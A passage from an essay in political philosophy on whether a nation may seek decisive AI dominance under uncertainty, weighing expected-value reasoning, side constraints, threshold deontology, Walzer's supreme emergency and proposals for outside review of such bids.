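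The obvious repair is to judge the two bets together. Elga replies that once the first bet is gone, the second offers the same money, with the same chances, as it would if the first had never existed, so a person who cares only about money has no reason to treat it differently. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, answer that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that someone with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also argues that Elga has not established his conclusion. The repair is more convincing for a government than for a gambler, because a government can put both proposals in one budget and vote on them together. It helps less when different people make the decisions years apart.

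Even if Elga is right, he shows only that each person should have a single probability. He doesn't say which one, and he allows that two rational people might reach different numbers from the same evidence. An American official and a Chinese one could both meet his standard and still disagree about the most important risks.

The most practical argument for a best guess is that people who refuse to give a number usually act on one anyway. Under expected value, dominance is better in the table if

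50 × P(A) > 15 × P(B) + 5 × P(C) + 60 × P(D)

where P(A) is the probability of state A, and so on. A minister who accepts these losses, thinks B, C and D equally likely, and chooses dominance is acting as if A had more than a 35% chance. If he also says that nobody can know the odds, he has still relied on that figure, but has made it harder for anyone to challenge him.

A minister who does give a number can show how far it would have to move before the choice changed. Dominance would still be better if a best guess of 60% fell by 25 points, but a best guess of 36% could fall by only one point. An outsider who suspects the estimate is self-serving can then judge whether a plausible amount of bias would change the choice.

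## Whether uncertainty supports firm limits on seeking dominance

The rules for choosing under uncertainty all treat dominance as an ordinary option, which a government may take if the possible losses compare well with those of the alternatives. Many philosophers think that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best result, and seeking unchecked power over other people may be one of them. If so, no nation should seek such power, even for safety, unless its case meets a far more demanding standard than a favourable comparison of losses.

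### A limit on action

The philosopher Robert Nozick called limits of this kind side constraints. They restrict what people may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of getting others to respect the same limits. *Duty and Doubt* gives the example of someone who could get other people to break fewer promises by breaking one of their own. Under a constraint against breaking promises, that person must still keep the promise.

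Advocates often defend American dominance as the way to prevent a worse Chinese one. That is a good reason if freedom from domination is a goal to promote, because a mild domination might prevent a harsh one. If it is instead a constraint on how each country may act, preventing a worse domination is not enough to justify imposing one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* explains that many people find such constraints paradoxical because, if a kind of act is wrong, more of it seems worse than less, so it is odd to forbid one such act that would prevent several. A common answer is that each agent owes its duties to particular people, and may not wrong one person to stop somebody else from wronging others. This answer is weaker when the same people would be dominated either way. Brazilians who expect to live under some country's unchecked power might prefer that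 it be America's, which is a reason to ask them.

The constraint would forbid domination. In the political philosopher Philip Pettit's account, one party dominates others when it has the power to interfere in their choices and they do not control that power. A nation with a decisive advantage would have that power over the rest of the world, whatever it promised. A nation that merely led its main rivals would not dominate them as long as they could still deter it. An international body with overwhelming power would not dominate the countries it affected if they all had effective control over it, but nobody has shown how to build such a body.

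### A sure harm for an uncertain benefit

One argument for a firm limit is that the harm of dominance is more certain than the benefit. By definition, an American decisive advantage would put nearly eight billion people outside the United States under a power they could not check. The benefit depends on guesses: that a rival would otherwise have gained the advantage, that the rival would have used it, and that trying to stop the rival would not cause something worse.

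But an expected-value calculation already discounts uncertain benefits. Suppose that a bid for dominance would certainly succeed, and that living under unchecked American power, even if Washington never used it, would be 0.005 times as bad as extinction. The harm is then 0.005. Suppose also that the bid would remove a 5% chance of Chinese domination, which would be 0.3 times as bad as extinction. The benefit is then 0.015, three times the harm. The certainty of the harm is a decisive objection only for someone who already thinks that imposing domination is wrong in a way the calculation leaves out.

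The harm is also certain only if the bid succeeds, and it is an added harm only if the rival would not have dominated the same people anyway. So the argument is strongest when parity is a real option, and it gives little guidance to someone convinced that one country or the other will win.

### Rules for people who misjudge in their own favour

The bargaining experiments and Yudkowsky's argument both suggest that leaders will overrate the good their own power would do. If so, even leaders who care only about consequences may get better results by following a rule than by judging each case on its merits.

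Suppose governments consider a bid for a decisive advantage on 100 occasions. On five of them, a bid would do 10 units of good, and on each of the other 95 it would do 3 units of harm. The governments recognise all the good opportunities, but self-serving judgement also leads them to make 30 harmful bids. In the last row of the table, impartial outsiders are assumed to miss some good opportunities and approve far fewer harmful bids.

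| Policy | Good bids | Harmful bids | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments judge each case | 5 | 30 | 50 − 90 = −40 |
| No government ever bids | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Governments bid only if outsiders accept the evidence | 3 | 4 | 30 − 12 = +18 |

On these invented numbers, a ban does better than biased judgement. But if a good bid were worth 20 units, the results would be +10, 0 and +48, and the ban would do worst. Bias is therefore a better reason for taking the decision away from leaders who stand to gain than for ruling out every bid. Outsiders improve the result only if they can tell good bids from harmful ones, and they have no earlier bids for AI dominance to learn from.

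Critics of such rules argue that if a rule is only a means to good results, it is irrational rule-worship to follow it when breaking it would do better. A defender can answer that the rule is meant to correct the judgement of precisely those leaders who feel sure they have found the exception. That answer fails if people with nothing to gain have examined the same evidence and agree with the leader.

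Rules also change what other countries expect. Shue (2005), in *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*, uses an argument from the economist Thomas Schelling to make this case against the Bush administration's doctrine of striking first. When states generally refrain from attacking first, each can wait, and its rivals can wait too because they know this. Once striking first becomes acceptable, each state has to fear that the other will attack out of fear. Shue is arguing against preventive war rather than preemption, which responds to an imminent attack. Building AI that could disarm China would give Beijing a similar reason to act first, as Katzke and Futerman argued.

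Shue allows that the argument does not apply to an enemy who will attack whatever anyone does, because a threat cannot make such an enemy more hostile. An advocate of dominance might put the Chinese Communist Party in this category. But Shue warns that the category is easily widened. After the invasion of Iraq, the American arms control official John Bolton said that whether Saddam Hussein had possessed forbidden weapons was not really the issue, since he had kept "a coterie" of nuclear scientists. Shue guesses that at least half the world's governments employ scientists who could build nuclear weapons. A doctrine aimed at any country whose laboratories might one day build superintelligence would be just as broad, and would frighten governments that had planned nothing.

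A rule against seeking a decisive advantage would be harder to maintain than one against attacking first, because everyone can see an invasion, but inspectors might miss a secret AI project.

### Risks to people who never accepted the estimates

Smith (2024) notes in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition* that many philosophers believe people have a right not to be put at risk of harm by others, as well as a right not to be harmed. A race for AI dominance would expose people in Nairobi and São Paulo to a greater chance that someone loses control of a superintelligence. The estimates meant to justify that risk come largely from American companies and officials, whom those people did not choose and cannot remove.

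The philosopher Thomas Scanlon judges a moral principle by whether anyone could reasonably reject it, and this test makes the complaint more precise. A Kenyan could reasonably reject a principle that lets any country seek unchecked power whenever its own government thinks this would make the world safer. Few Americans would accept that principle if China invoked it. But someone in Taipei could reasonably reject an absolute ban on seeking such power if China were about to gain a decisive advantage and only an American bid for dominance could prevent it. American restraint would then expose her to danger based on estimates that she, like the Kenyan, had not accepted.

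No government can get the consent of eight billion people. Ordinary life would stop if every risk required consent, since every driver endangers pedestrians. Smith acknowledges that attempts to spell out the right run into "notorious puzzles". A weaker demand is easier to defend. A government that wants to expose the whole world to a serious risk should show its evidence to people outside its own country and answer their objections. A secret briefing to its own legislature would not meet this demand.

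### When nobody knows whether an act breaks the rule

A government usually can't tell in advance whether a larger data centre or a better missile defence will lead to unchecked power. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, describes three ways for an absolute constraint to deal with such doubts:

- It can forbid any act that has any chance of violating it. But nearly every act has some chance, so this would forbid almost everything.
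- It can forbid only acts that are certain to violate it. Almost nothing is certain, so this would forbid almost nothing.
- It can forbid acts whose chance of violating it exceeds some threshold.

Huemer gives the example of criminal trials. If courts had to be absolutely certain of guilt, they could never punish anyone, but under any lower standard they will punish some innocent people.

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised a difficulty for using a threshold in 2006. Tarsney retells their example in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Two skiers are heading down a mountain by different paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills a different group of ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. He believes he ought to kill a deliberate attacker but must never kill someone who is innocently unaware of the danger, and he cannot be sure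 which of these each skier is.

Suppose he may shoot if the chance of innocence is below 10%, and each skier independently has an 8% chance of being innocent. Judged separately, each shot is then permissible. But the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 15%, so it seems he may not shoot both.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch replied in 2008 that a threshold avoids this contradiction if the constraint is based on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object only to the chance that he himself is innocent. That chance is 8% however many other people the marksman shoots, and nobody bears the combined 15%, so the marksman may shoot both.

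Their reasoning gives a different result when the same people bear every risk. Suppose a programme for AI dominance has 20 steps, each with an independent 3% chance of giving the United States unchecked power. Every step is below the 10% threshold, but the chance that at least one gives it that power is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. Unlike the skiers, a Brazilian is exposed to all 20 risks and can object to them together. A government that accepts this defence of thresholds therefore has to judge its programme as a whole rather than approve each step separately.

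Tarsney answers Jackson and Smith differently, by treating whether to shoot each skier as a separate choice. He acknowledges the awkward result that the marksman may kill both skiers with one bullet if he could also have shot them separately, but not if a single bullet for both was his only option. Judging each choice about AI separately might let a government reach dominance one step at a time.

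Tarsney also gives a reason to set the threshold at 50%. Suppose that keeping a duty is better than any ordinary benefit and breaking it is worse than any ordinary loss. If a risky act is at least 50% likely to break the duty, the safe act has at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of value, and a better chance of reaching some levels. No one who prefers better outcomes could then have a reason to take the risk. He concedes that 50% is too lenient for serious wrongs, since a judge should not ignore a 49% chance that the defendant is innocent. But a government that thought its programme more likely than not to give it unchecked power would exceed even this lenient limit.

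Another way to apply the rule is to judge intentions. Some absolutists forbid people to aim at a harm but allow them to cause it as a side effect of something worthwhile. Aschenbrenner's plan aims at the power to overcome every rival's defences, so it would violate such a rule if the constraint covers that power. Anthropic's favourable scenario is harder to classify because its overwhelming American advantage grows out of an ordinary lead. Huemer reports that Jackson and Smith doubt people can be certain even of their own intentions. That doubt is reasonable when a government says it wants only safety but welcomes the supremacy that comes with it.

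### Letting the limit give way

An absolute ban on seeking dominance could permit a catastrophe. Suppose China were weeks from a decisive advantage, reliable evidence showed that its leaders planned mass murder, and only an American bid for dominance could stop them. The ban would still require the United States to let China win. Kant accepted such results, but many people regard them as proof that a moral theory is mistaken.

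Threshold deontology is an attempt to avoid this result while keeping constraints. On this view, a constraint applies even when breaking it would do somewhat more good than harm, but no longer applies when the consequences of keeping it are terrible enough. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone may not torture an innocent person to save two lives but may to save a thousand. Some versions use one fixed threshold for every constraint, while others set a higher threshold for worse acts.

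In *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), the legal philosopher Alexander attacked Michael Moore's version of threshold deontology. Moore replied in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), where he summarises the charge that thresholds are "hopelessly ad hoc and arbitrary". Nobody can say why the threshold should be 1,000 lives rather than 900. Alexander also found a perverse result just below the threshold. If the number of people in danger is one too few to justify killing an innocent person, it may be permissible to pull one more person into danger and then kill the innocent person to save them all.

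A government that races for AI dominance could provoke its rival into racing, then cite the rival's progress as proof that the threshold for seeking dominance had been reached. The threshold would therefore have to exclude dangers that the government had helped to create, but it would be hard to prove whether it had done so.

Arbitrariness is a less serious objection to a policy than to a moral theory. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is no more correct than one of 29, but a town is better off with either than with none. A government can likewise choose a demanding threshold without claiming that the moral facts change at that point.

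One way to set a threshold is to change the earlier formula so that the benefits of seeking dominance have to be k times as large as the costs:

s·Δw + q·Δr > k(Δm + d)

In the third row of the worked example, the benefits were 0.040 and the costs 0.022, so seeking dominance passes if k is 1 but fails if k is 2. If k is 10, the benefits have to exceed 0.22, ten times the costs. If preventing war still contributes 0.010, seeking dominance would have to cut the chance of rival domination by more than 70 percentage points, which is possible only if that chance started above 70%.

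Requiring benefits to be many times the costs gives some protection against biased estimates, because an advocate who doubled every benefit would still fall far short of the threshold. But an advocate could meet it by describing defeat as worse and worse. If rival domination counted as 100 times as bad as extinction, preventing even a 1% chance of it would easily pass. A sound threshold therefore also needs a minimum probability.

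### Walzer's supreme emergency

The best-known threshold in the ethics of war is the political theorist Michael Walzer's "supreme emergency". Sandin (2008), in *Supreme Emergencies Without the Bad Guys*, quotes his two definitions. The first requires a danger that is imminent and "of an unusual and horrifying kind". The second requires imminent danger to a community's "deepest values" and collective survival. Walzer's main case is Britain in 1940, facing Nazi Germany with few means of striking back. He argued, hesitantly, that Britain's situation justified bombing German cities, though the laws of war protect civilians. He also held that this protection still applies when leaders override it, so they are guilty of a wrong even if they had to commit it.

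Critics object that Walzer's supreme emergency exemption contradicts his attacks on utilitarianism and terrorism. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, defends it as consistent and tightly limited. Walzer was writing about how to fight a war that has already begun, so using the exemption to justify a peacetime bid for dominance extends it.

Permanent subjection to a foreign dictatorship would surely be a grave enough harm, but losing the world market for AI would not. Imminence is a bigger obstacle. *The Internal Morality of Criminal Law* explains that the law of self-defence requires it because a distant attack may never come. The attacker may change his mind or may only have meant to frighten. The evidence about China leaves even more room for doubt, since it does not show that Beijing has decided to seek a decisive advantage, let alone what it would do with one.

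Advocates can reply that it may be too late to act once the danger is imminent. President Bush said much the same about threats in a 2004 interview that Shue quotes. This reply is serious if a lead of a few months in superintelligence could be decisive, as Aschenbrenner thinks. It suggests asking whether now is the last chance to prevent the disaster, rather than how soon the disaster will arrive. But people can always claim that a chance is about to disappear. An advocate should have to show what the United States could do this year that it could not do next year, and why an agreement or a smaller lead would not preserve that chance.

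Walzer adds that the emergency measure must not bring about an even worse disaster, and his only example of a worse disaster is the destruction of humanity. This condition is especially hard for a bid for AI dominance to meet, because a rushed superintelligence could destroy humanity. Sandin asks how leaders could know that they were meeting the condition, since emergencies are usually times of haste and confusion. Even clear proof that China was about to win would therefore not justify the bid unless the United States also had strong evidence that it could control what it built.

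Some advocates want dominance mainly to stop anyone from building a misaligned system, and that danger may involve no enemy. Sandin's closest example is a community of small farmers whose way of life is producing a deadly flu virus. They don't know this, there is no time to explain, and only forced isolation or risky compulsory treatment can prevent a pandemic. He thinks a version of Walzer's exemption might extend to such innocent threats but doubts that this extension is defensible. In the farmers' case, at least, the evidence is compelling. Sandin and Wester (2009) warn in *The moral black hole* that a related argument for emergency measures, based on the mere possibility that morality will break down, has problems similar to those of Pascal's wager.

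### Who judges the exception

How firm a limit with exceptions is depends on who applies them. *Emergency Politics After Globalization* examines the ideas of the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who defined the sovereign as whoever "decides on the exception". If a president alone decides when the threshold for seeking dominance has been reached, the threshold restrains the president very little. *Contracting for Catastrophe* finds the same weakness in John Locke, who let rulers go beyond the law for the public good but didn't settle who would judge whether they had served it.

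In *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, Waldron considers whether an enemy could invoke the exemption too. Beijing could point to American essays that discuss defeating its nuclear deterrent and claim that its survival is under imminent threat. If each government may judge its own emergency, both could claim the exemption at once, which would permit the race that the limit was supposed to prevent.

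Buchanan and Keohane (2004), in *The Preventive Use of Force*, propose rules to keep one government from making this judgement alone. A state that wanted to use force preventively would first have to reach an agreement with a diverse group of states, present evidence to the UN Security Council, and agree to an impartial review afterwards. The state would face sanctions if the review found that it had misled others or used too much force. States that had wrongly opposed the action could also face sanctions, so that no state could block every proposal without consequences. If the Security Council refused, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies with similar rules.

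The proposal concerns military action, but a similar procedure could place the burden of proof on any state that wants a decisive advantage in AI. Inconclusive evidence would then count against the attempt. The review that the proposal requires afterwards would not work, however, because nobody could impose sanctions on a state that could overpower everyone else. Outsiders would have to approve or reject the attempt before the state gained the advantage, and keep some control over how it used its AI. Choosing the judges would also be difficult. China and the United States can each veto action in the Security Council, and a coalition of only American allies would be a poor check on American judgement. The coalition would need members such as India and Brazil, which have their own reasons to fear both powers.

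### Three standards compared

The case for dominance would have to meet different requirements under an absolute ban, a high threshold or a shifted burden of proof. The threshold below combines Walzer's conditions with the multiplier of 10.

| | Absolute ban | High threshold | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely the danger must be | No probability is enough | Above 70% in the worked example | Likely enough to persuade impartial judges |
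| How near | Makes no difference | Imminent, or the last chance to act | So near that waiting for better evidence is too risky |
| On whose evidence | Makes no difference | The government's own, unless the rule adds a check | Evidence that outsiders have examined |
| Alternatives | The government must keep to them | All serious ones have failed | The government must show why they would fail |

The published case for dominance meets none of these standards. Its leading advocates give no probability of rival domination, and the evidence about Beijing's intentions is too weak to support a probability above 70%. The United States also has not exhausted the alternatives, which include a verified agreement and a modest lead that leaves China's deterrent intact.

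All three standards leave room for a great deal of competition, because they limit the pursuit of unchecked power and not every advantage.

| Act | Absolute ban | High threshold | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting models and networks from theft and attack | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Developing AI while rivals can still deter an attack | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Export controls that preserve a limited lead | Permits | Permits | Permits |
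| Export controls as part of a plan for permanent supremacy | Forbids | Forbids except in an emergency | Forbids without outside approval |
| Building the means to disarm a nuclear rival | Forbids | Forbids except in an emergency | Forbids without outside approval |

Which row a project belongs in is better judged by whether a rival could still retaliate if the project worked as planned than by whether the project is called defensive. A missile defence that stops a few stray warheads leaves the rival's deterrent in place, but one that can stop every missile left after a first strike helps to disarm the rival, even if its builders consider it defensive.

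Export controls are harder to classify because the same rule on chips can serve a limited purpose or a bid for supremacy. Refusing to sell a chip is much less coercive than destroying a data centre, and a government can reverse the refusal. But controls can also be one step in a wider programme aimed at supremacy. A government could make the limited purpose more credible by stating how large a lead it wants and offering to relax the controls in return for inspections. If it refused to say how large a lead would be enough, other countries would have good reason to suspect that it was seeking supremacy.

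Sabotage of a rival's superintelligence project, which Hendrycks and colleagues propose as a deterrent, is hard to place in the table. A state might sabotage a project to preserve parity, so a ban on seeking unchecked power would not necessarily forbid it. Shue's norm against striking first would forbid an armed attack, but perhaps not a cyberattack that harms nobody. But a government that sabotages every foreign project while continuing its own is seeking dominance, even if it describes the sabotage as deterrence.

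The three standards would differ most if a rival were close to a decisive advantage. A ban would require the United States to accept defeat, a threshold would let it act on its own judgement, and a burden of proof would require it to persuade others in time. A government could prepare by agreeing now on who the judges are, what evidence they may see and how quickly they must answer. It would then have less excuse for deciding alone, and the judges would have a realistic chance to stop it if the evidence was poor.
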